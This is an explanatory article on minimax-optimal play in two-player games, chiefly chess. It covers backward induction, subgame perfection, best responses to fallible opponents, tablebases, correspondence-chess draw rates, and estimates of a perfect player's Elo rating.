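# Minimax-optimal play and practical strength against fallible opponents in two-player games

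## What does it mean to play a two-player game perfectly?

In game theory, a way of playing is optimal if it secures the best result a player can guarantee against every possible opponent. In chess that result is probably a draw. Most strong players expect two flawless opponents to draw from the starting position, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player who never makes a losing mistake will never lose with either colour, and the definition requires nothing more. Such a player might draw with most competent opponents and finish tournaments behind rivals who sometimes blunder but also win. Calling the lower-placed player "perfect" seems odd because the definition ignores how often opponents make mistakes.

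### The game and its tree

Chess is a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information. *Perfect information* means that the players take turns and both see the whole position and every earlier move. *Zero-sum* means that one player's gain is the other's loss. In tournaments and in *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016), chess scores add up to one rather than zero, since the winner gets 1, the loser 0, and each player ½ for a draw. But as Martin Schmid points out in his doctoral thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), shifting all the scores by a constant doesn't change either player's reasons for choosing a move.

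*Finite* means that every game must end, and chess is finite because of its drawing rules. The game is drawn automatically when the same position occurs for the fifth time, or when each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move by either player. Players may claim a draw earlier, at the third occurrence or after 50 such moves each. Pawns only move forward and captured pieces stay off the board, so players can restart the move count only a limited number of times.

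A *game tree* shows all the ways such a game can go. Its root is the starting position, each branch is a legal move to a new position, and each leaf is a final position with a result. A *strategy* is a complete plan for one player. It gives a move for every position in the tree where it is that player's turn, including positions that the player's own earlier moves would prevent from arising.

### Working backwards

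The tree of chess is far too large to draw, but six leaves are enough to show the method. Suppose White moves first and has three moves, with invented names:

- Trade: the game ends in a draw
- Press: Black replies with
  - Hold: draw
  - Slip: White moves again, with
    - Convert: White wins
    - Coast: draw
- Gamble: Black replies with
  - Refute: Black wins
  - Miss: White wins

*Backward induction* starts at the leaves. The last decision in the tree is White's, after Press and Slip. White can win with Convert or draw with Coast, so that position is worth 1 to White. One step earlier, after Press, Black chooses between Hold, which gives White ½, and Slip, now worth 1. Black wants White's score low and picks Hold, so the position after Press is worth ½. After Gamble, Black picks Refute (0) over Miss (1), so that position is worth 0. At the root, White can choose Trade (½), Press (½) or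 Gamble (0). The best of these is ½, so the game is a draw.

The number this procedure assigns to a position is its *game-theoretic value*, the result when both sides play perfectly from there. A *value-preserving move* is one that does not worsen the mover's value. Trade, Press, Hold, Convert and Refute are value-preserving, but Gamble, Slip, Coast and Miss are not. No move can improve the mover's value, because the value before the move already assumes the best choice, so a player's value improves only when the opponent errs.

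The same labelling works on any finite tree, and programmers call it the minimax algorithm. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses it to prove that every such game falls into one of three classes. If some first move leads to a position labelled as a win for the first player, the first player can force a win. If every first move leads to a win for the second player, the second player can force a win. Otherwise, the best first move leads to a draw, and both players can guarantee at least a draw. Tic-tac-toe and draughts are in this third class, but nobody knows which class chess is in.

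### What Zermelo and von Neumann established

Textbooks usually credit the three-way result to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. His argument used sets, although many textbooks say he proved the result by backward induction. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper into English and traced the first proof by backward induction to a book that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. For any position, Zermelo defined the set of continuations by which White wins whatever Black does, and a larger set by which White at least avoids losing. If the smaller set has members, White can force a win. If only the larger one has members, White can force a draw and no more. If both are empty, Black can force a win. Nothing rules out the last case for the starting position, and Schwalbe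 and Walker corrected a history of game theory that claimed Zermelo had shown that the first player cannot lose.

Zermelo wanted to give "winning position" an exact meaning without appeal to "subjective-psychological notions such as the 'perfect player'". He recognized the gap between perfect play and winning play but set it aside, warning at the outset that his considerations "do not deal with any method of practical play".

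Zermelo was more interested in the length of a forced win. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because if White reached some position twice on the way to a win, White could have played on the first visit as on the second and won sooner. The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected in 1927 that Zermelo had assumed Black would also play the same way on both visits. László Kalmár repaired the proof soon afterwards, for a much wider class of games, by showing that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position.

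For chess a difficulty remained, because Kalmár's "position" has to include everything that affects the rest of the game. The chess rule on repetition compares the placement of the pieces, the side to move, and the castling and en-passant rights. It ignores the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters under the fifty-move rule. Mehmet Mars Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, gives a short solution. For each position P that White can win, let H(P) be the highest count at which White can still win. (A win at a high count is also a win at any lower one, since White then has more time.) In each such position, White plays a move that would still win if the count were H(P). If play then goes from P to Q without a capture or a pawn move, White is still winning in Q with the count one higher, so H(Q) is larger than H(P). H therefore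 rises with every such move by either side, so no position can repeat, because its H would have to be larger than itself.

Neither White nor Black therefore needs to repeat a position to win. The value of chess would stay the same if the game dropped the repetition rule or declared a draw the second time a position occurred. The proof does not extend to the fifty-move limit, and a different limit could in principle change the value.

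Zermelo, König and Kalmár all took a winning position as given and asked how fast the win comes. In 1928 von Neumann took up the question of how a player should choose when the result depends on the opponent's choices too. Write *u*(σ, τ) for White's score when White follows strategy σ and Black follows strategy τ (an average score, if chance plays any part). Von Neumann's minimax theorem is then

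*v* = max over σ of ( min over τ of *u*(σ, τ) ) = min over τ of ( max over σ of *u*(σ, τ) )

On the left, White finds the worst score each of its strategies could get against any Black strategy, then picks the strategy whose worst score is highest. On the right, Black does the same with the roles reversed. Both calculations give the same number *v*, the value of the game. Backward induction is enough to prove this for chess or the small tree above. The theorem also covers games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves, provided the players may choose at random. Random choice is needed even in Matching Pennies, where two players each show a coin at the same time. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) uses Matching Pennies as an example of a game where neither player has a winning strategy.

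A strategy is *minimax-optimal* if it secures at least the game-theoretic value whatever the opponent does. Schmid illustrates this with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn against every reply. The other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen against one. The max-min player takes the pawn, even against a beginner who has no hope of finding that reply.

### Optimal at the start, optimal everywhere, best against one opponent

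In the small tree White has six strategies, since there are three first moves and, for each, two choices in the position after Slip. The four that begin with Trade or Press guarantee the draw. One of these is "Press, then Coast", in which White presses and, if Black slips into a lost position, takes a draw anyway. This strategy is still minimax-optimal, because the max-min formula evaluates a strategy only by its worst case, and in the worst case Black holds. Schmid concludes more generally that a player who follows an optimal strategy, taking each side in turn, cannot lose on average, but may fail to profit from any of the opponent's mistakes, even when the opponent plays very badly.

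Requiring a strategy to be *subgame-perfect* closes this gap. A *subgame* is a position and everything that can follow from it, treated as a game in its own right. A subgame-perfect strategy is optimal in every subgame, including those that can be reached only through a mistake. In the small tree, it must include Convert, the only optimal move after Black's mistake. Only "Press, then Convert" and "Trade, then Convert" meet this requirement.

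The surviving strategy that begins with Trade shows how little has changed. White would punish any mistake, but Trade ends the game in a draw on the first move, so even a weak opponent never gets the chance to make one. Subgame perfection requires a player to exploit mistakes that have already happened, but gives no credit for inducing them. It treats Trade and Press as equally good, so any preference among moves that keep the draw has to come from some other criterion.

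Preferring Press requires some assumption about Black. A *fallible opponent* is one who sometimes plays moves that are not value-preserving, and on present evidence every human does. In early December 2026 the world champion, Gukesh D, and his challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, played the ninth game of their title match. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), both ran very short of time, and Gukesh was close to losing until Sindarov blundered on move 32. They agreed a draw nine moves later. The assessment is a judgement, not a proof, but if it is right, two of the best players in the world made mistakes that cancelled out, leading to the draw that perfect play would probably have given.

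Against a fallible opponent, the natural measure is the *expected score*, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. A *best response* to an opponent's strategy is a strategy with the highest expected score against it. Schmid's procedure for finding one is almost the same as backward induction. It still takes the maximum at White's positions, but at Black's positions it replaces the minimum with an average, weighting each reply by how often this opponent plays it.

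Suppose Black makes a mistake after Press one time in five and misses the refutation after Gamble seven times in ten. Press followed by Convert then has an expected score of 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while Gamble has an expected score of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

| White's strategy | Guaranteed score | Optimal in every subgame | Expected score against this Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, then Convert | ½ | yes | 0.5 |
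| Trade, then Coast | ½ | no | 0.5 |
| Press, then Convert | ½ | yes | 0.6 |
| Press, then Coast | ½ | no | 0.5 |
| Gamble, then Convert | 0 | no | 0.7 |
| Gamble, then Coast | 0 | no | 0.7 |

The best responses to this Black begin with the one first move that a minimax-optimal player never makes. But if Black misses the refutation less than six times in ten, "Press, then Convert" becomes the best response, and if Black always finds it, Gamble loses every game. The guaranteed score depends only on White's strategy and the rules of the game, while the expected score also depends on how Black plays, which White has to learn or guess.

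The table also shows that a best response may include bad moves in positions it never reaches. "Gamble, then Coast" scores as well as "Gamble, then Convert" because the position after Slip does not come up. This can cause problems for programs that learn by playing against themselves, with each version finding a best response to the version before. Schmid gives a small perfect-information game in which this process can alternate forever between two pairs of strategies instead of settling on perfect play. One player's strategy is open to severe punishment each time, because that player's best responses neglect positions that did not come up in the previous round. The problem disappears if every best response in the sequence is also subgame-perfect.

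### Solved games, and how far chess is solved

Researchers who solve games by computer distinguish three levels of solution. A *weak* solution gives each player a practical method that secures at least the game-theoretic value from the starting position, which is a minimax-optimal strategy. A *strong* solution gives best play from every legal position, which amounts to a subgame-perfect strategy for each player. An *ultra-weak* solution establishes the value of the starting position and need not include any method of play.

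Hex is the usual example of an ultra-weak solution. John Nash showed that the first player must have a winning strategy on every square board, because a draw is impossible and the first player could steal any winning strategy the second player had. His argument doesn't identify the winning moves. Claude Shannon, who published one of the first papers on computer chess in 1950, noticed that if chess allowed passing, a similar argument would show that White can always at least draw. White would play a winning first move if there was one and otherwise pass, leaving Black with the mirror image of a position that has no winning move. The argument fails for real chess because players can't pass.

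Checkers, the 8×8 form of draughts, is weakly solved. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team finished proving that both sides can force a draw from the standard start, after 18 years of computation on up to 200 desktop machines at a time. Such a proof only needs to show that each side gets at least a draw against every reply. Once the opponent has blundered, a move that keeps the draw is enough, even if another move wins. A weak solution may therefore contain any number of moves like Coast. Tic-tac-toe is strongly solved, and so is Connect Four on its standard board, where the first player can force a win.

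Weak solutions take less computation because the search can skip most of the tree. In the small example, once the search has found that Trade secures ½ for White and that Black can answer Gamble with Refute, the result of Miss cannot change the value, so the search can skip it. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and Schmid notes that in favourable cases it reduces the number of positions the search must visit to about the square root of the total. However, the search provides no guidance for the positions it skips, and a fallible opponent may well steer into them.

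Shannon estimated that chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible games, and even the square root of that number, 10⁶⁰, is far too many to search. By a more recent estimate, chess has about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, compared with about 5 × 10²⁰ for checkers. As of December 2026, no one has solved the starting position, even ultra-weakly.

The solved part of chess is at the end of the game, when few pieces remain. A *tablebase* is a database that gives the exact value of every position of a given kind, usually with the distance to the end. Its makers use backward induction, starting from the checkmates, so within its range a tablebase is a strong solution that covers every position, including those that perfect players would never reach. Tablebases now cover every non-trivial ending with up to seven pieces, kings included. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free seven-piece set, as revoof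 announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* on Lichess, a free chess site.

Eight-piece tables are only partly complete. In February 2026 the site published tables for a large subset of the eight-piece positions that arise in practice, according to Lichess' *Op1*. Marc Bourzutschky computed the tables, which take up 63 tebibytes. They cover positions with one pair of opposing pawns, as de Man explained in a January 2026 post that Ajedrecista (2026) quotes in *Tablebase suggestion*, on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. With the pair fixed in place, the calculation can be split into slices that need about 82.5 gigabytes of memory each, which makes it manageable. In the same thread, de Man, posting as syzygy (2026), took the announcement as a sign that a nine-piece set was under way.

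Some of the wins in these tables are very long. In 2022, Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position where the forced win takes 584 moves without the fifty-move rule. Under tournament rules, the opponent can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a tablebase's value for a position is exact only for a stated set of rules.

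## What does a perfect player do when several moves keep the draw?

White has 20 possible first moves in chess. If the game is a draw, minimax gives the same value, ½, to every first move that doesn't lose. cosmobobak, the pseudonymous developer of a strong chess program, expects only f3 and g4 to lose, two pawn moves that weaken the shelter of White's king. If so, a minimax-optimal player would have 18 equally good first moves and no reason to prefer the usual advance of a centre pawn to a small push at the edge of the board. The same problem recurs on every later move while the position stays drawn.

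The ties arise because chess has only three results, so minimax can sort moves into at most three classes. A finer scoring system would leave fewer ties. One scheme, discussed in ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, would score a win 5–0, an equal draw 2–2, and a draw where one side keeps an advantage, such as rook against knight, 3–1. Perfect play under that scheme might differ from perfect play in chess, because players would also aim for the 3–1 draw.

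### Won and lost positions

Moves also tie in won positions, where several may keep the win. Tablebases break these ties with the distances they store. A winning player picks the move that leads to the shortest distance, and a losing player picks the longest. Three distances are in common use:

- *Distance to mate* counts the moves until checkmate.
- *Distance to conversion* counts the moves until a capture, a promotion or checkmate, whichever comes first.
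- *Distance to zeroing* counts the moves until checkmate or a move that resets the fifty-move count (a capture or a pawn move).

These distances can differ greatly. With king, queen, bishop and knight against king and knight, mate can take up to 107 moves, but the first conversion never takes more than six. A player who minimizes the distance to mate may choose a route that the fifty-move rule turns into a draw. The Syzygy tables avoid this by storing the result under the fifty-move rule together with the distance to zeroing, according to *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* in the python-chess documentation. A player who minimizes that distance always wins in time, but may push a pawn instead of mating in two, because the push resets the fifty-move count one move sooner.

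All three distances depend on the winner wanting to end the game soon and the loser wanting to delay it. In a drawn position, neither of two perfect players gains from a quick or slow finish, whether they draw by repeating moves, exchanging down to bare kings, or waiting for the fifty-move rule. A programmer could still define a "distance to the draw", but it would not measure which side is more likely to make a mistake.

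### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show what a tie conceals. X can open in a corner, in the centre or on an edge (the middle square of a side), and with perfect play all three openings draw. But they leave O with different numbers of safe replies:

- After a corner opening, only the centre is safe, so seven of the eight replies lose.
- After a centre opening, the four corners are safe and the four edges lose.
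- After an edge opening, four replies are safe: the centre, the two corners next to X, and the opposite edge.

After any of the losing replies, X can force a win. For example, if X opens in a corner and O takes the opposite corner, X takes a third corner and threatens to complete a side of the board. O has to block. X then takes the last corner and threatens two lines at once, and O can block only one.

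Suppose O picks its first reply at random and plays perfectly afterwards. O picks a losing reply with probability 7/8 after a corner opening and 1/2 after a centre or edge opening. A losing reply gives X a win, which scores 1, and any other reply leads to a draw, which scores 1/2. The corner opening therefore has an expected score of 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 15/16, while the centre and edge openings each have an expected score of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

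Now suppose that O always replies in the centre when it is free, and otherwise picks the first reply at random. The corner opening becomes harmless, because this O always plays the one safe reply. The edge opening is harmless too, so X can force O to guess only by taking the centre first.

| X's opening | Value with perfect play | Expected score if O replies at random | Expected score if O prefers the centre |
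|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | ½ | 15/16 | 1/2 |
| Centre | ½ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Edge | ½ | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The best opening therefore depends on O's habits, even though all three keep the draw. The tutorial *Minimax Strategy* suggests breaking ties at random. If X chooses its opening at random from the nine squares, its expected score is 5/6 against the random replier and 19/36, barely more than a draw, against the opponent who prefers the centre. X would never lose, but would miss some of the available wins against both opponents.

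The choice matters less against a much weaker opponent. If O plays at random for the whole game, X can open in a corner and play so that O draws only by taking the centre (one chance in 8), then picking the one square that blocks X's line (one in 6), and then doing so again (one in 4). X therefore wins 191 games in 192 on average. With best play, X also wins more than nine games in ten from a centre or edge opening, because even if O's first reply doesn't lose, O is likely to blunder soon afterwards.

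### Three players who never make a losing mistake

cosmobobak's remarks come from an online discussion about what rating a perfect chess player would have. Another participant pointed out that several quite different players fit the description, and defined three of them. All three always choose a value-preserving move. They differ in how they choose when there is more than one, and they need names:

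- *Random* picks any value-preserving move, each with equal probability.
- *Fastest* does the same in drawn positions, but wins as quickly as possible from won positions and holds out as long as possible in lost ones.
- *Guided* lets a strong engine, such as the current version of Stockfish, choose among the value-preserving moves.

Random and Fastest play drawn positions the same way. In won positions, Random may move pieces back and forth for a long time, but it eventually wins. The fifty-move count is part of the position, so as the limit approaches, only moves that make progress preserve the win.

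The participant expected Random and Fastest to win very few games from the starting position against today's engines. Many moves that a grandmaster would call bad do not lose. Random plays them as readily as good ones, so its position should get worse until few drawing moves are left. At that point it starts to play very accurately, because it never chooses a losing move.

A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect. The model scores drawn positions from 0 to 6. At 0, any concession by Random loses the game, and if the opponent's mistakes raise the score to 7, Random is winning. On each turn, Random has one move that concedes nothing, one that concedes one point, one that concedes two, and so on. At 3, for example, four moves keep the draw, conceding 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. On average, Random concedes half of its current score. At 0, it always plays the only drawing move.

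Suppose the game starts at 3 and the opponent slips by one step on every turn. A player who concedes nothing reaches 7 in four turns and wins. Random wins that quickly only if it picks the best move four times in a row, which has probability 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/7, or 1 in 840. It could still win later, but it keeps losing the ground it gains from the opponent's slips. As Random gets closer to winning, more of the moves available to it concede ground without losing the game, so it is more likely to pick one.

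The opponent can also draw more easily, because most of its reasonable moves keep at least the draw if Random is close to losing. cosmobobak similarly predicted that a player who chooses arbitrarily among drawing moves would make it "very easy for Stockfish" to hold the draw.

Nobody can build Random or Fastest, because both would need the exact value of every position, and tablebases supply that only for endings with few pieces. Nobody knows how many moves keep the draw in a typical middlegame position, or how much damage the average drawing move does. The model also treats every concession as equally likely, which may not be true of real positions. Still, the main step in the argument seems sound. A rule that considers only the final result has no way to preserve an advantage that falls short of a win.

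Guided would hold on to such advantages, since engines rate positions on a much finer scale than win, draw and loss. It can do this only because the engine's search is limited. With unlimited time and memory, Stockfish would calculate every line to the end of the game and rate all the drawing moves equally, leaving Guided with no more basis for choosing among them than Random has. The engine's estimates are useful because they indicate how a game between imperfect players is likely to go, which the exact values do not.

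Guided is also less precisely defined than the other two players, because its moves depend on the engine, its version, the hardware and how long the engine runs. A choice that works well against one group of opponents may work less well against another. Game theorists break ties in a more principled way by assuming that every player occasionally slips, but they too must assume which slips are likely.

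Guided also needs exact values, to screen out losing moves. But an engine that almost never plays a losing move comes close to Guided without screening. If chess is a draw, games between the best engines suggest that they almost never play a losing move.

### How good is the evidence that chess is a draw?

Some of the best evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs its world championship final as an all-play-all tournament, usually with 17 players. Marjan Šemrl won the 24th final, which began in 2009, with six wins and ten draws (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*). Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th, which began in 2015, with only three wins (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*).

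Wins then almost disappeared. Jon Edwards won the 32nd final, which began in 2020, with two wins and 14 draws, but The Spectator found that neither win owed much to his play. One opponent had apparently entered the wrong move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding the forfeiter's games and the clerical slip, the tournament had one decisive result in 120 games. Edwards had spent thousands of hours trying unsuccessfully to win a single game. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he used one of his games from the final to show how difficult winning at this level had become.

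The 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins followed from Dronov's sudden death during the event (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. The other six missed out because they had already drawn with Dronov. A year later, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

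Results are similar one level below the final. A poster in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 Candidates' event, and attributed the decisive game to a blunder that wasn't among the engine's top five moves. In August 2025, ICCF announced that 13 players had shared first place in another of its tournaments.

These results don't prove that chess is a draw, since they may also reflect the players' use of similar software. When all 55 finished games in the 33rd final were draws, Uski (2023) wrote in the TalkChess thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that this was no wonder with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. If Stockfish can't find some very deep win for White, perhaps none of its users will either. The 584-move win in the eight-piece tables shows that forced wins can be far too long for any engine to find by search alone.

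But if White can force a win, every one of those 126 draws contains a mistake by White, and so do nearly all the games in the other recent finals. The trend is harder still to reconcile with a forced win, because White should at some point have started winning more as engines improved and players found more of the winning moves. Instead, wins have become rare for both colours. A forced win for Black is even less plausible, since White usually has the better chances in practice. By far the simplest explanation is that perfect play leads to a draw, though a forced win too long and obscure for any current engine to find would produce the same results.

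Games between engines point the same way. cosmobobak puts the chance of a win when Stockfish plays itself from the starting position at less than 1%. In the *ELO rating* thread, another poster reported that Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings in their regression tests, which compare new versions with old ones, in June 2023. Decisive games had become so rare that the tests wasted computing time. By the same poster's estimate, at three minutes a move an engine has to be more than 200 rating points weaker than Stockfish before it loses even occasionally from a balanced position. (A gap of 200 points normally predicts an expected score of about 0.76 for the stronger side.)

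Engine tournaments therefore start from openings that favour one side. cosmobobak explains that organizers look for early positions where engines agree that the favoured side is about as likely to win as to be held to a draw. Each pair of engines plays the position twice, swapping colours, so neither gets an advantage. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one has shown it is stronger. On the scale in the model above, these openings start near 7, where a single small mistake can change the result.

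Correspondence players have begun to try the same remedy. In November 2025, a poster in the TalkChess thread *ICCF tries to value draws* described an experimental tournament with openings of this kind for strong players. The poster wrote that with a free choice of openings, "it would all be draws".

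## What rating would a perfect chess player have?

Chess players usually measure strength with an Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system. If A's rating is *R*(A) and B's is *R*(B), A's expected score against B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. Conversely, an average score of *E* corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)) points. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and *E*, so in the long run the rating stays near the level where expected and actual scores match.

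Only the difference between two players' ratings affects the predicted result. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) makes this point about the separate rating systems of the international federation, the US federation and the online sites.

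One participant in the online discussion that cosmobobak joined expected a perfect player who picks at random among moves that keep the draw to draw 97 to 99% of its games against grandmasters. If it draws 98% and wins 2% against opponents rated 2600, its score is 0.98 × ½ + 0.02 = 0.51, which corresponds to a lead of 7 points and a rating of 2607. The same participant thought Stockfish would win over 99% of its games against almost any group of humans. A score of 0.99 against the same opponents corresponds to a lead of 798 points, or a rating of about 3400. On these estimates, Stockfish would be rated almost 800 points above the perfect player, even though it may sometimes play a losing move.

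The perfect player's rating would also depend on its opponents' ratings. If it drew every game against engines rated 3600, its rating would be 3600. If it split its games evenly between the engines and the grandmasters, its rating would settle near 3117. The formula would then predict a score of 0.95 against the grandmasters and 0.06 against the engines, but its actual scores would be 0.51 and 0.50.

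### Four estimates

The discussion opened with four attempts to put a number on perfect play.

The first argument starts from a player who picks legal moves at random and very occasionally plays a perfect game by luck. Shannon's rough figures are 35 legal moves per position and 40 moves per game. In the worst case, only one of the 35 moves keeps the draw each time, so the random player finds all 40 with probability (1/35)⁴⁰. A draw is worth ½, so the player's expected score against perfect play is at least half that probability. The original calculation put this score at 5 × 10⁻⁶², which gives a rating gap of 24,520 points. Adding 477, a published rating for random play, gave a rating of at most 24,997 for perfect play. But half of (1/35)⁴⁰ is about 9 × 10⁻⁶³, so the gap should be about 24,825 and the limit about 25,302.

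This argument does not depend on the opponent being perfect. A random mover who finds 40 drawing moves in a row gets at least a draw against anybody, so the limit applies to every possible player. But the argument assumes that the game ends by move 40. When another participant pointed out that games between computers last 64 moves on average, the limit rose to 40,126. The drawing rules allow games of several thousand moves, so an opponent who wants to win can prolong the game much further, and the figure is not a true upper limit.

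The 477 rating for random play is also unreliable. According to an answer in the forum thread *chess elo of random play*, it comes from a tournament between eccentric chess programs and versions of Stockfish that played some moves at random. About a third of the field did worse than the random mover, and Stockfish itself was rated only 2708, below the best grandmasters. One participant guessed that random play would rate around −300 in a more ordinary pool.

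The second estimate replaces the random mover with a player who chooses at random among three sensible moves. This player's expected score is at least half of (1/3)⁴⁰, or 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰. The original calculation rounded this up to 5 × 10⁻²⁰ and got a gap of 7,720 points; the correct figure is 7,754. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has reached, is surely stronger than this player, so the gap between him and a perfect player should be smaller. That gives an upper limit of 10,636 (originally 10,602) for a perfect player's rating. The estimate's weak point is its assumption that one of the three sensible moves always keeps the draw. If a perfect player can reach a position where the only saving move looks ridiculous, the sensible player never finds it, and the argument no longer gives a limit.

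The third estimate comes from *God's Chess Rating* (Rutman, 2021), which plotted the draw rates of humans and engines against their ratings. A straight line through the points reaches 100% at 5237. The reasoning is that players below that rating still sometimes beat each other, so they can't be perfect. Rutman called the figure "a stab at a lower bound" and expected the real curve to flatten as it approached 100%, which would put a perfect player's rating even higher.

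The draw rate has risen faster than this line. Stockfish already draws over 99% of its games against itself from the starting position, and rating lists put it below 4000. Also, even if everyone rated below 5237 makes losing mistakes, a player who makes none doesn't necessarily have a higher rating, as the perfect player with 2607 points shows.

The fourth estimate extrapolates from search depth. Ferreira (2013) ran the engine Houdini 1.5a against itself at different depths, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one side). To place the results on the human scale, Ferreira compared the engine's play at 20 plies with play in the 2013 Candidates Tournament and rated the engine at 2894. Each extra ply added about 66.3 points. If a game lasts 80 plies, searching to the end requires 60 more, so the estimate is 2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6872.

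Ferreira's own experiment showed diminishing returns from extra depth, so a constant gain per ply is hard to justify over a range four times as deep as any tested. Extrapolating to perfect play is also a problem because an engine that searches to the end of every game gives all drawing moves the same score. A poster in the TalkChess thread *Modern Computer Chess Theory* predicted that a program with very deep search but no positional knowledge might avoid losing to weak engines but would often draw with them.

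| Method | Original figure | Corrected arithmetic | With 64-move games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | at most 24,997 | 25,302 | 40,126 |
| Random sensible moves | at most 10,602 | 10,636 | 15,217 |
| Draw rates | above 5,237 | – | – |
| Search depth | about 6,872 | – | 10,054 |

Another approach rates players by their moves instead of their results. In *KWR's Screening Tests with Houdini 3 of Several Famous "Mercurial Performances"*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who screens games for cheating, gives a "very very rough" rule that a player's rating is 3550 minus 1.5 times their scaled average error. A player with zero error would therefore be rated 3550. But the rule measures errors against Houdini 3, so a perfect player would lose points whenever it disagreed with that engine, even when the engine was wrong.

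### Why the gaps don't add up

The first two estimates measure the gap between two players and add it to a known rating. This works under the Elo formula, which assumes that odds multiply. If A outscores B by 3 to 1, and B outscores C by 3 to 1, then A should outscore C by 9 to 1. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, stress that multiplying odds is a much stronger assumption than transitivity, which only requires A to beat C.

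Elo can rank players wrongly even when head-to-head results give a clear order. Suppose player 1 scores 0.51 against each of players 2 and 3, and player 2 scores 0.99 against player 3. If all pairs meet equally often, Elo ranks players by total score. Player 2 has 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48 and player 1 has 1.02, so player 2 gets the highest rating despite losing on average to player 1. A perfect player who breaks ties at random could easily be in player 1's position, with a strong engine as player 2.

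cosmobobak's contribution to the discussion raises a further difficulty. Imagine a player, Tuned, who plays the best response to one particular engine, including losing moves that the engine won't refute. Tuned may do far better against the engine than a perfect player does, and still lose to the perfect player, who punishes every such move. In invented numbers, Tuned scores 0.9 against the engine, Perfect scores 0.51 against the engine, and Perfect scores 0.7 against Tuned.

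These scores correspond to leads of 382, 7 and 147 points. No three ratings can produce all of them, so the ratings depend on which games take place. With the engine's rating set at 0:

| Games played | Perfect | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Each plays only the engine | +7 | +382 |
| Tuned plays both; Perfect and the engine never meet | +529 | +382 |
| Perfect plays both; Tuned and the engine never meet | +7 | −140 |

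Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that this happens whenever the gaps fail to add up. Their model leaves out draws, but their proof, like the table, compares schedules in which only one chain of games connects any two players. They also proved that any schedule connecting all the players has exactly one set of ratings at which no further change is expected. The ratings can therefore look stable even though they depend on the pairings.

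Perfect beats Tuned, Tuned beats the engine, and Perfect narrowly beats the engine, so the three have a clear order and don't quite form the rock-paper-scissors cycle that participants described. Cycles can occur only among players who make mistakes, because nobody averages more than half a point a game against a perfect player over two games with the colours swapped.

### How common are cycles in real games?

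*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the strategies of most games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because very strong players have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, and very weak ones lose to almost everybody.

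They tested the idea on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. For most games, they assembled about 1,000 programs by varying the search depth and the random choices, and added some that tried to lose. They played all the programs against each other and looked for a mixture that none of the others could beat on average. The programs in this mixture formed the first cluster. After removing this cluster, they repeated the procedure on the rest and used each cluster's size to measure cycling. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength.

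Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess, which was not among the nine. They used a collection of over a billion online games, sampling 120,000 a month for the largest site. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as a single strategy, and calculated the average score between every two bands. Both the clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked between 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar bulge for xiangqi (Chinese chess), also using rating bands.

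This is weak evidence about individual players. Each band averages thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle among bands is not a cycle among styles. Neighbouring bands score close to 50% against each other, so chance can easily change which one comes out ahead. Czarnecki and colleagues found that adding noise to a purely Elo-based game was enough to produce large clusters. Where two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score using the Elo formula, which can't produce a cycle. These gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so the method may account for some of the narrowing there.

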